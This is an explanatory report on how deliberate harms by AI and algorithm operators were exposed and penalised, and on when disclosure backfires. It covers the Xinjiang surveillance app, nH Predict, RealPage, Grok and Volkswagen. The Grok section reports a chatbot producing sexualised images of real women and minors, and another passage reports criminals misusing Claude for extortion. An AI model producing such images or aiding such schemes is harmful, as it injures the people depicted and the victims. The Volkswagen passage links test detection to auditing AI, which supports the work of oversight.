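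## How have deliberate harms by AI operators come to light, and what followed?

Most disclosure duties in the new AI laws are too recent to have exposed anyone, so the known cases came to light in other ways. Four of the five cases below involve AI systems or pricing algorithms. The fifth, Volkswagen's emissions software, is older and much better documented. Only Volkswagen has pleaded guilty, and some of the claims about the other four cases are still allegations.

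### The police app in Xinjiang

Chinese authorities were holding up to a million Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims in "political education" camps, according to estimates that Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019) considered credible. Police and other officials in Xinjiang use a phone app to send details about residents, including the colour of their cars, to a central system called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform. The platform sends back the names of people to investigate, and police detain some of them.

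Human Rights Watch obtained a copy of the app in early 2018 and hired Cure53, a Berlin security company, to reverse engineer it. The code listed behavior that officials should find suspicious, including using too much electricity, using a phone registered to somebody else, having any of 51 network tools such as WhatsApp, and "not socializing with neighbors, often avoiding using the front door". The app also prompted officers to investigate people whose relatives had a new phone number or links abroad.

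This is very clear evidence of purpose, because the operator had written its criteria down as explicit rules. The app also scored officials on how well they completed their tasks, which gave them a reason to follow up the names. The researchers couldn't log in or connect to the central servers, so they learned what officials had to look for, but not how the platform weighed each clue or whom it picked.

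The authorities say the surveillance targets terrorists "with precision". Some of the instructions fit that account, such as checking phones for violent videos. But Human Rights Watch found that many, perhaps most, of the flagged behaviours had no clear relationship to terrorism. The app's developer and its parent company, a state-owned military contractor, had not answered the researchers' letter when the findings were published.

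The penalties came from abroad, when the US government imposed sanctions in July 2020 on Chen Quanguo, the region's Communist Party secretary, as Human Rights Watch had recommended. The sanctions were a response to the wider abuses, so the app accounts for at most a small part of the decision. Human Rights Watch pointed out that no independent court or free press inside China could hold the government to account, and there is no public sign that the authorities have shut the platform down.

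### UnitedHealth and the predicted length of care

The closest case to the invented threshold insurer is UnitedHealth, a US insurer that runs Medicare Advantage plans (private plans that the government pays to cover mostly older people). Its subsidiary naviHealth built nH Predict, a program that predicts how many days of rehabilitation a patient will need by comparing them with about six million earlier patients. Patients' families sued in November 2023, alleging that UnitedHealth used these predictions in place of doctors' judgement to end care too early.

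The lead plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, who broke his leg and ankle at 91. Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, reports that the insurer covered about 19 days of his rehabilitation and that his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. Potter's newsletter persistently criticizes health insurers, but this piece partly corrected viral posts that had presented the case as new.

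Those posts said the program had a 90% error rate. The plaintiffs allege that patients who appealed won about 90% of the time and that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. If so, out of 10,000 denials, 20 would be appealed and 18 overturned. But patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the 90% can't be assumed to apply to everyone else. The 0.2% is also far below the 12% of denied requests that patients or their doctors appealed across all Medicare Advantage plans in 2023, although the two figures may not count the same things.

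The best public evidence that anyone wanted this result comes from naviHealth's internal documents, which reporters at the health news site STAT obtained. In 2023 the company aimed to keep rehabilitation stays within 1% of the length the program predicted, and staff who missed the target risked discipline, according to Potter. Managers who trusted the program might also have set such a target, but a 1% margin leaves a nurse or doctor little room to decide that a patient needs another week.

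UnitedHealth denies that nH Predict makes coverage decisions and calls the plaintiffs' questions about it a "faulty premise". The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) cites a Senate investigation which found that the insurer's denial rate for such care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. The increase doesn't show that the extra denials were wrong.

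The judge ordered UnitedHealth to hand over records going back to 2017. They cover the program's goals and expected benefits, the savings the insurer projected when it bought naviHealth, the evaluation and pay of the staff who recommended care, and the work of its internal AI review board. The judge did not require the source code or the data behind the program, because these were not relevant to whether the insurer broke its contracts. The plaintiffs will therefore see roughly what the managers saw, which is more useful for showing intent than the inside of the model.

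Records exchanged in a lawsuit normally stay with the lawyers until someone files them in open court, so the public may wait years to see them, or may never see them if the parties settle. No court has yet decided whether UnitedHealth did anything wrong, and the court has not ordered it to stop using nH Predict. *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026) shows that the two sides were still arguing in August 2026 over whether UnitedHealth could add a new defence. Humana, which also used nH Predict, faces a similar lawsuit.

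### RealPage and the rents

RealPage, a Texas company, sells software that recommends a rent each day for each vacant apartment. It based these recommendations partly on private data about what competing landlords nearby were charging. Each landlord could see only the recommendation, not any one rival's figures.

ProPublica, a non-profit newsroom, exposed the practice in October 2022, mostly from public statements by the company and its customers. At a 2021 conference, a RealPage vice president mentioned rent rises of up to 14.5% and asked a colleague what part the software had played. "I think it's driving it, quite honestly," the colleague replied. RealPage promised on its website that landlords could beat the market by 3% to 7%. One of the software's designers told the reporters that leasing agents had "too much empathy". Former employees said landlords adopted as many as 90% of the software's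 recommendations.

The company was selling higher rents to landlords, and they were the audience for this publicity. Few tenants knew that the software existed. The remark about empathy was unlikely to embarrass anyone at a property conference.

Renters began suing within months, and the Justice Department and eight states sued in August 2024. The department quoted a landlord who liked the product because it used other subscribers' data and who called this "classic price fixing". It also quoted a RealPage executive who saw "greater good in everybody succeeding" than in landlords competing with one another. These statements are good evidence that people at RealPage wanted rents to rise. They don't prove that the software raised rents, since ProPublica itself wrote that a housing shortage made the software's role hard to isolate. They also don't prove that the arrangement was illegal, and no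 court has ruled on that.

RealPage said its software reduced the risk of collusion, because landlords who set rents by hand phone competitors to ask about prices. Its lawyer later claimed that the company's use of data had led to lower rents and fewer vacancies.

The federal settlement, which the Justice Department proposed in November 2025, would stop the software from using competitors' private data to set rents, though the company could still train its models on such data once it was a year old. The company would also have to remove features that limited price cuts and accept a court-appointed monitor. It admitted no wrongdoing and paid no fine, and it told customers that the changes were "already made or planned", according to ProPublica.

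Renters fared better in their own lawsuits against RealPage and about 50 of the largest apartment owners and operators. In October 2026 a federal court approved settlements worth nearly $360 million (Strupp, 2026, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*). That sum is substantial but small next to the $10.2 billion an investment firm paid for RealPage alone in 2021. Greystar, the largest US landlord, also agreed to pay nine states $7 million, according to Courthouse News. Several states are still pursuing RealPage and argue that its deal with the Justice Department doesn't end their claims (Law360, *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*).

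In 2017, long before the journalists looked at RealPage, the Justice Department spent months reviewing the company's purchase of its only significant competitor in rent-setting software, and allowed the deal. The review covered the merger and not how the software used data, which may explain why the department didn't object. The case is still a reason not to assume that a regulator who has studied a company knows what the company is doing.

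### Grok and the undressed photographs

Around the start of 2026, users of the social network X found that xAI's chatbot Grok would edit photographs of real people to make them appear nearly naked. Grok produced thousands of sexualised images of women and minors, according to Reuters' *Musk dealt blow over Grok deepfakes, but regulatory fight far from over* (2026). Many of the images appeared on X itself, so victims, reporters and officials could see what Grok was doing without access to the model or a leaked document.

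The users who typed the requests clearly wanted these images, but it is harder to say whether xAI did. X's safety account blamed users, announcing that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face consequences, and the tool kept running. Reuters found that Grok was still making sexualised images on private request until 14 January. CNN reported that Elon Musk may have personally intervened against safeguards on image generation. This would be the strongest evidence of intent in the case, but nobody has established that it is true. Without it, the facts fit an operator that knew about the harm and tolerated it for a couple of weeks. They don't show how much xAI gained.

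Governments reacted unusually fast. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok, and Britain, France and Italy opened investigations. On 26 January the European Commission began formal proceedings over whether X had assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok to its service (Jahangir, 2026, *Regulators Are Going After Grok and X*). Ireland's communications minister, however, had said that responsibility lay with the users (Tech Policy Press, *Tracking Regulator Responses to the Grok Undressing Controversy*).

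On 14 January xAI restricted image editing, saying that it was blocking images of people in skimpy clothing "in jurisdictions where it's illegal". It did not name the jurisdictions. An operator that had come to regard the images as wrong would presumably have blocked them everywhere. Malaysia restored access on 23 January after X added safeguards (Interaksyon's *Elon Musk's Grok faces global scrutiny for sexualized AI deepfakes*).

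In June, journalists found that Grok was still hosting sexualised deepfakes of famous women, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026). Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened its investigation on 12 January and was still publishing updates in October (Ofcom, 2026). It can fine X up to 10% of its worldwide revenue. The threat of losing users in whole countries led the company to make partial concessions long before any regulator reached the point of fining it.

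### Volkswagen on the road

Volkswagen's diesel software is the best example of outsiders catching a deliberate deception by measurement, although it was not AI. The company programmed its cars to recognise an official emissions test, from signs such as a motionless steering wheel, and to turn the pollution controls fully on only then. Regulators' laboratory results were therefore accurate but did not show what the cars emitted on the road. In 2013 researchers at West Virginia University, working for a non-profit group that had expected American diesels to be clean, tested the cars on ordinary roads with portable instruments. One model emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. After the results came out in May 2014, Volkswagen blamed technical faults and unusual driving conditions for more than a year. It confessed in September 2015, after US regulators threatened not to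 approve its next year's models. In 2017 it pleaded guilty and agreed to pay $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties, in addition to the much larger cost of buying back cars. Two employees went to prison in the United States.

The road test worked because the car could not detect that it was being tested. An auditor of an AI system would also need to test it without being detected. If the threshold insurer knew which claims came from the regulator, it could lower the cut-off for those claims alone.

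### Operators whom nobody can name

Investigators knew whom to blame in all of these cases, but often they don't. In early 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong sent fraudsters about $25 million after a video call in which the other participants, including the finance chief, were fakes. Disclosure and labelling duties don't reach such fraudsters, or someone who makes a fake nude of a classmate and posts it from a throwaway account.

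The work therefore falls to the companies that such people depend on, most importantly model providers, web hosts, payment firms and the platforms where victims and audiences are.

Model providers can read what their customers ask for, which outside investigators cannot. OpenAI reported in February 2026 that it had banned a person linked to Chinese law enforcement, who had used ChatGPT as a kind of work diary to record a campaign to harass and silence the Chinese government's critics abroad. ChatGPT had refused to help the same person with a plan to smear Japan's prime minister, but later entries suggested that the operation went ahead without it. OpenAI also described a dating scam that targeted Indonesian men. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that a criminal had used its Claude model to steal data from at least 17 organisations and demand ransoms. That November it described an espionage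 campaign against about 30 targets, which it attributed to a group backed by the Chinese state.

These reports show that providers do catch deliberate misuse, some of it serious, and that they usually respond by closing the account and warning the victims or the police. Closing an account is a light penalty for a fraud ring that can open another, or switch to a model it runs on its own computers, where no provider is watching. Each provider chooses which of its cases to report, nobody outside verifies them, and no provider knows how many misusers it missed. A rise in the number of banned networks might reflect more misuse or better detection.

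Providers have less reason to help when the misuse is popular. Grok is a difficult case because xAI made the model, ran the chatbot and owned the platform that displayed the images, so it controlled every check that might have stopped an anonymous user.

Pressure on hosts and payment firms can work even when the operators haven't been identified. In 2024 the San Francisco city attorney sued the operators of 16 websites that "undress" people in photographs, some of them as unnamed defendants, and several of the sites have since gone offline or blocked Californians. Civitai, a large site for sharing image-generating models, banned models of real people in May 2025, citing payment firms' demands as one reason. Payment firms can drop a customer quickly because they need no proof of intent or court order, but this also endangers lawful sites that they merely find embarrassing.

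In September 2026 Ofcom warned technology companies that they had only weeks left to introduce measures against illegal intimate images and deepfakes. Such rules limit how far an image spreads, but they affect its maker only if the platform keeps records that help the police. The victim still has to live with any copies that were not blocked.

### Routes and outcomes

| Case | How it came to light | What is established | What followed | Did it stop? |
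|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xinjiang app | Outsiders obtained the app and took it apart | The instructions to officials | Foreign sanctions, mainly for the wider abuses | No sign of it |
| UnitedHealth | Leaked documents, then a lawsuit | The existence of the program; the wrongdoing is alleged | Forced handover of records | Unknown |
| RealPage | Company boasts and former staff, then lawsuits | Use of rivals' private data; illegality is alleged | Nearly $360 million for renters, a proposed monitor | Partly |
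| Grok | Images that anybody could see | The images and xAI's delay; who decided is disputed | Temporary bans, investigations | Partly |
| Volkswagen | Independent measurement on the road | Deliberate cheating, by guilty plea | $4.3 billion in penalties, prison | Yes |

Mandated disclosure exposed none of the five. It probably came closest with Mobile Fortify, an app that lets US immigration agents identify people by pointing a phone at their faces. 404 Media revealed the app from leaked emails seven months before the Department of Homeland Security named its supplier in January 2026, in the yearly inventory of AI uses that federal agencies must publish. The inventory officially confirmed the app and added some useful detail, including on safeguards that were still unfinished while agents were already using it. There is fierce political dispute over whether the app is a deliberate harm, and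 the department defends it as lawful.

The quickest response, about two weeks, came in Grok's case, where the harm was visible. Volkswagen held out for more than a year after the road-test results came out, and RealPage's renters waited four years from the first article until their payments were approved. Visibility doesn't fully explain the difference, because the Xinjiang findings were also public and detailed. In the two cases where an operator changed course quickly or completely, somebody could shut it out of a market. Indonesia could block Grok, and US regulators could refuse to certify Volkswagen's cars. The same kind of pressure made American banks sensitive to their lending figures in the years when they wanted to merge.

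Most of the evidence of purpose came from messages operators wrote for people on their own side. RealPage was writing to landlords, naviHealth to its staff, and the Xinjiang app's developers to police officers. An organisation that wants a harmful result usually has to tell someone what to do or persuade someone to buy it, and those messages can leak. Employees and customers are therefore valuable witnesses, as employees are in corporate fraud. An operator with a small, well-paid team and no need to advertise would be much harder to expose.

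The five cases are a poor sample because all of them were discovered, and undiscovered harms probably differ from them in the ways that matter. For corporate fraud, the collapse of Arthur Andersen allowed researchers to estimate that about two-thirds of cases stay hidden. Nothing comparable has happened for AI, so nobody knows what share of the harms these five represent. The cases also can't show that disclosure duties fail, because most of these duties are new and a duty that deterred an operator from starting would leave no case to list.

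Nearly all of these routes could easily miss the threshold insurer. It sends its rejections in private letters to individual patients, so no public output would alarm anyone. No roadside instrument can measure the rejections, and the managers have no reason to boast to customers about the cut-off. Someone would have to leak the record of the managers' decision, or a patient would have to find a lawyer willing to spend years getting it.

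## When does transparency help the operator who intends the harm?

The small model of the operator's choice treats disclosure as a cost, *C*, that is never below zero. But some operators gain from disclosure, so their *C* is negative. An operator that earns 10 from a harm and another 2 from disclosing it does better by disclosing. The extra 2 can come from customers who drop their guard, rivals who learn what they need to know, critics who settle for a report instead of a penalty, or people's fear once they know the operator is watching.

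### Advisers who have given fair warning

An adviser has a *conflict of interest* when personal gain gives them a reason to act against their duty, as when a doctor earns a fee for steering patients into a drug trial. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) tested what happens when advisers disclose such a conflict. Cain's doctoral dissertation, which has the same title, describes the experiment in full.

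The 147 participants, students at Carnegie Mellon University, were either guessers or advisers. Guessers saw a jar of coins for about ten seconds from three feet away and earned more the closer they came to its value. Advisers examined the jar closely, knew that it held between $10 and $30, and wrote down a suggested value for a guesser. Some advisers earned more when the guess was accurate. Others had a conflict of interest because they earned more when the guess was too high. In one group with this conflict, guessers saw a note disclosing it in large bold type under the advice.

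| Average per jar (true average $18.16) | Adviser gains from accuracy | Adviser gains from high guesses, undisclosed | Adviser gains from high guesses, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Advice minus adviser's private estimate | $0.82 | $3.32 | $7.10 |
| Guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of guesser's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Guesser's earnings | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |
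| Adviser's earnings | $1.69 | $1.50 | $1.86 |

Disclosure more than doubled the advisers' exaggeration. Guessers who knew about the conflict of interest discounted the advice by about $2.50 more, but the advice had risen by $4. Cain and colleagues offer two explanations. Advisers may feel less guilty about misleading someone who has been warned (*moral licensing*), or they may inflate their advice because they expect the guesser to discount it (*strategic exaggeration*).

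The differences in earnings fell just short of statistical significance. The coin jars were also an awkward choice, because people tend to undervalue them, so inflated advice sometimes moved a guess closer to the true value. Cain therefore describes a second study, in which 261 people estimated the prices of four Pittsburgh houses that had sold for between $175,000 and $200,000. Advisers with no conflict of interest suggested about $204,000 on average, those with a hidden conflict $236,000, and those who had to write out their conflict by hand $255,000.

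Disclosing a conflict of interest can also make bad advice harder to refuse. *The paradox of disclosure* (Sah, 2023) describes an experiment on a ferry, where a man offered passengers a choice between $5 and a lottery ticket worth less on average. When he recommended nothing, 8% took the ticket, and when he recommended the ticket, 20% did. When he added that he would get a bonus if they took it, 42% did, although they trusted him less. They didn't want to imply that he was crooked or to cost him his bonus. In a similar experiment, 84% of people followed bad advice when the adviser disclosed the conflict in person, and 52% did when a third party disclosed it.

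### When the licence disappears

The effect depends heavily on what else the adviser has to lose. Church and Kuang (2009), in *Conflicts of Interest, Disclosure, and (Costly) Sanctions*, paired 202 students as advisers and investors, and let the investors keep their money instead of investing it. Some investors could also choose in advance to fine an adviser whose advice turned out badly wrong. The fine took 25 points from the adviser and cost the investor 10. On a scale of 1 to 100, advice was off by this much on average:

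| | No fines | Fines possible |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict hidden | 20 | 20 |
| Conflict disclosed | 15 | 10 |

Disclosure alone did not clearly help, since the fall from 20 to 15 could be chance, but it did no damage. Combining disclosure with possible fines halved the error, even though only 15% of the investors who knew about the conflict chose to fine. Advisers evidently feared a penalty that most investors did not intend to use.

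Some advisers can also refuse a conflict of interest. In *Nothing to Declare*, Sah and Loewenstein (2014) had people estimate the number of filled dots in a grid with help from advisers. When advisers could not avoid the conflict, their advice overshot the true number by 92 dots with disclosure and 29 without. When they could choose how to be paid, 63% accepted the conflict if it would stay hidden and 33% if they had to disclose it. Average advice then overshot by 8 dots with disclosure and 62 without. Sah (2019), in *Conflict of interest disclosure as a reminder of professional norms*, found that disclosure typically reduced bias among working financial and medical advisers, whose professions tell them to put clients first.

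Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, argue that disclosure works well in experiments that make it unrealistically clear who is lying. Church and Kuang's advisers, for example, knew the range that contained the true value and faced a fine if they strayed too far. A real doctor who overprescribes can say, perhaps sincerely, that the drug seemed right for the patient.

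That objection is weaker against deliberate harm, because an operator who intends the harm knows the true range. But the operator often has the same deniability. The threshold insurer's managers can say they were fighting fraud, and nobody fines them automatically when a rejected claim turns out to be valid. Moral licensing is an unlikely danger with those managers, because it requires a conscience. It could matter more for the staff who carry out the policy. A claims reviewer who feels bad about a doubtful rejection may feel better if the policy document says, on page 40, that the company gains from rejecting claims.

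### Rivals who read the price list

In October 1993, the Danish competition authority decided to publish the prices that individual firms actually charged for ready-mixed concrete. Suppliers had official list prices but secretly gave customers discounts averaging 25% to 31%. The authority hoped that builders would use the figures to shop around. *Government-Assisted Oligopoly Coordination?* (Albaek, Møllgaard and Overgaard, 1997) reports that average prices of the reported grades rose by 15% to 20% within a year, while inflation ran at 1% to 2%.

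Suppose two suppliers both charge 100. Either could quietly offer a builder 80 and win the order, and the other might not find out for months. Each supplier has reason to undercut, so prices stay low. Once the authority publishes every supplier's prices, the other supplier sees the 80 and matches it. The discount then wins few extra orders and costs both suppliers money, so neither has much reason to offer it, even if they never meet or agree on anything.

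The timing in Aarhus fits this account. The authority released the first figures in April 1994, and prices rose by 20% to 25% between April and July. Before that, some suppliers' prices had differed from the average by up to 30%. By the end the gap was 2% to 4%, and the biggest discounts had disappeared. Prices rose less in Copenhagen, where the published figures covered only half of the production sites.

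Albaek and colleagues also looked for innocent explanations. Construction was recovering in 1994, but concrete output was still below its 1991 level, and in 1987 the industry had produced over 50% more while using about 41% of its capacity. Wages were flat and cement got cheaper. The study's main weakness is that they had little to compare the published prices with. The authority refused to give them its data from before January 1994, and there were no public figures for the regions it had left out. By the time the authority stopped publishing prices in December 1996, it had concluded that actual prices had moved closer to list prices only by going up.

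In other markets, publishing prices has sometimes helped buyers and sometimes sellers. Ater and Rigbi (2019) estimate in *Price Transparency, Media and Informative Advertising* that prices fell by 4% to 5% after Israel made supermarkets post all their prices online. Cheap chains quoted the media's price comparisons in their advertisements. Luco (2019) found in *Who Benefits from Information Disclosure?* that an online register of petrol prices in Chile raised stations' margins by 9% on average. Margins rose least, and sometimes fell, in the areas where drivers searched most, which were also richer.

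The same kind of publication can help sellers or buyers, depending on who makes more use of it. Danish concrete suppliers had good reason to study the published figures because they were few, sold an identical product, and could deliver only about 20 miles away. RealPage is a clearer case of information helping sellers, since its software used landlords' private data and gave tenants nothing. A regulator who published each health insurer's exact cut-off for rejecting claims would run a similar but smaller risk. An insurer that had kept a lenient cut-off for fear of losing contracts might discover that all its rivals were stricter and tighten its own. The regulator could avoid this by instead publishing how many valid claims each insurer rejected, which employers can use and which embarrasses the strictest insurer most.

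### A report in place of a penalty

Fox observed that when people demand accountability, elites tend to offer transparency instead. An operator who expects *C* to be small gives up little by doing so. Companies can also offer transparency before anybody passes a law. Zalnieriute (2021), in *"Transparency Washing" in the Digital Age*, examines transparency initiatives by IBM, Google and Facebook, and argues that they draw attention away from how much power the companies have and what they do with it. The debate shifts from whether to allow a practice to how to disclose it.

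Disclosure has become the default remedy for conflicts of interest. Loewenstein, Cain and Sah note in *The Limits of Transparency* that virtually all policies on such conflicts include it. Cain and Banker think its most consequential fault may be that it tends to displace efforts to reduce the conflicts themselves.

An organisation can get credit for openness while obscuring the important fact, as in Fox's opaque transparency. *The Uses and Abuses of Transparency* (Heald, 2022) gives a British example. Britain ranks high in international comparisons of budget openness, yet for more than 25 years its Treasury maintained that it used private finance for public projects because this gave better value. It still maintained this in 2018, when the civil service's chief executive told a parliamentary committee that the main motive was to keep the debts off the government's books. Heald also warns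 that a government may deliberately overwhelm readers with material.

Nobody can observe the law that legislators would otherwise have passed, so it is hard to show that transparency displaced a penalty. California's governor vetoed a stricter AI bill and later signed one built on disclosure, but the stricter bill had already failed, so the realistic alternative may have been no law at all. New York lawmakers required notices of personalised prices and then moved to ban the practice within a year, so disclosure doesn't always reduce political support for stronger rules. Zalnieriute's account shows what companies stand to gain from offering transparency in place of penalties, but it can't show how often they persuade legislators to accept it.

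### Operators who want an audience

Some operators want people to know they are being watched. Heald traces the link between transparency and surveillance to the philosopher Jeremy Bentham, whose *panopticon* was a prison designed so that inmates could never tell whether a guard was looking. Inmates who know they might be watched control their own behavior, which removes most of the guard's work. The police in Xinjiang would lose much of their control over residents if nobody knew that the police collected information.

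Researchers have measured such *chilling effects* mostly in democracies, after Edward Snowden revealed in June 2013 that the US National Security Agency was collecting internet data on a huge scale. Penney (2016), in *Chilling Effects*, compared traffic to Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects before and after that month. Views fell by roughly 20% to 30%, and the longer trend also turned downwards. Marthews and Tucker, in *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior*, found that Google searches fell for terms that people thought might get them into trouble with the government.

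Reading an encyclopedia is legal, so these falls probably include many people who had nothing to hide. The evidence is still of little use for judging operators who seek publicity, since the agency had fought to keep its programmes secret. Page views also can't be used to separate fear from other causes, such as fading interest, and people who avoid an article might still attend a protest. A police force that openly detains people presumably has a larger effect, but that effect is much harder to measure because surveys of frightened people are unreliable.

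An operator who wants to intimidate people can tell them it is watching without saying what it looks for, so that they avoid anything that might count. Publishing its criteria could reduce this fear, because people could stop worrying about anything not on the list. But this would help very little if the list included everyday acts such as using the back door, rather than only a few serious crimes.

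### Indignation or resignation

Exposure can also discourage the people who are supposed to act on it. *Indignation or Resignation* (Bauhr and Grimes, 2014) compared trust in institutions, interest in politics and political involvement across countries with different levels of corruption. In highly corrupt countries, more transparency tended to go with resignation. Bauhr and Grimes explain this as a collective action problem. People who learn that one official takes bribes may complain to that official's superior, but if they learn that nearly all officials do, they have nobody to complain to and little reason to think that others will join in. Comparisons between countries can't prove that transparency caused the resignation, because countries differ in many other ways.

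Informed people may also solve the problem at their own expense. In Benin, households with better access to community radio knew more about health and education. IGC's *Transparency*, an article from a development research centre, reports that they were also more likely to pay officials for mosquito nets that the government was supposed to hand out free. Their villages got no more free nets or school supplies than others. More of their children could read, so the information helped them, but it put no extra pressure on the officials. The threshold insurer would benefit if publicity about its rejections led patients to save up for their own treatment.

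### Would it help to stop publishing?

Disclosure itself harmed the Danish builders, because the figures let suppliers coordinate without having to guess. Disclosure also caused the exaggerated advice about coin jars. Giving the victims more power would help in both cases, but a regulator can also change who discloses, what they disclose and to whom. For instance, a third party can announce the adviser's conflict of interest, or an authority can publish average prices that show builders what to expect without exposing any one supplier's discounts.

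Withholding information would not help the households in Benin, who would still pay for their nets and might buy fewer of them. It also would not stop a company that had escaped a penalty by publishing a report. In both cases, the information is harmless or even useful, but people have no way to penalize the official or the company. An operator can exploit this by claiming that transparency only makes people cynical and should be reduced, when the operator would lose far more if people gained the power to act.

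Publicity about police surveillance helps the police intimidate residents, but only because the police can detain them and they have no recourse. A city that announces speed cameras also wants drivers to know it is watching, but few people object, because drivers can contest a fine in court and vote out the council.
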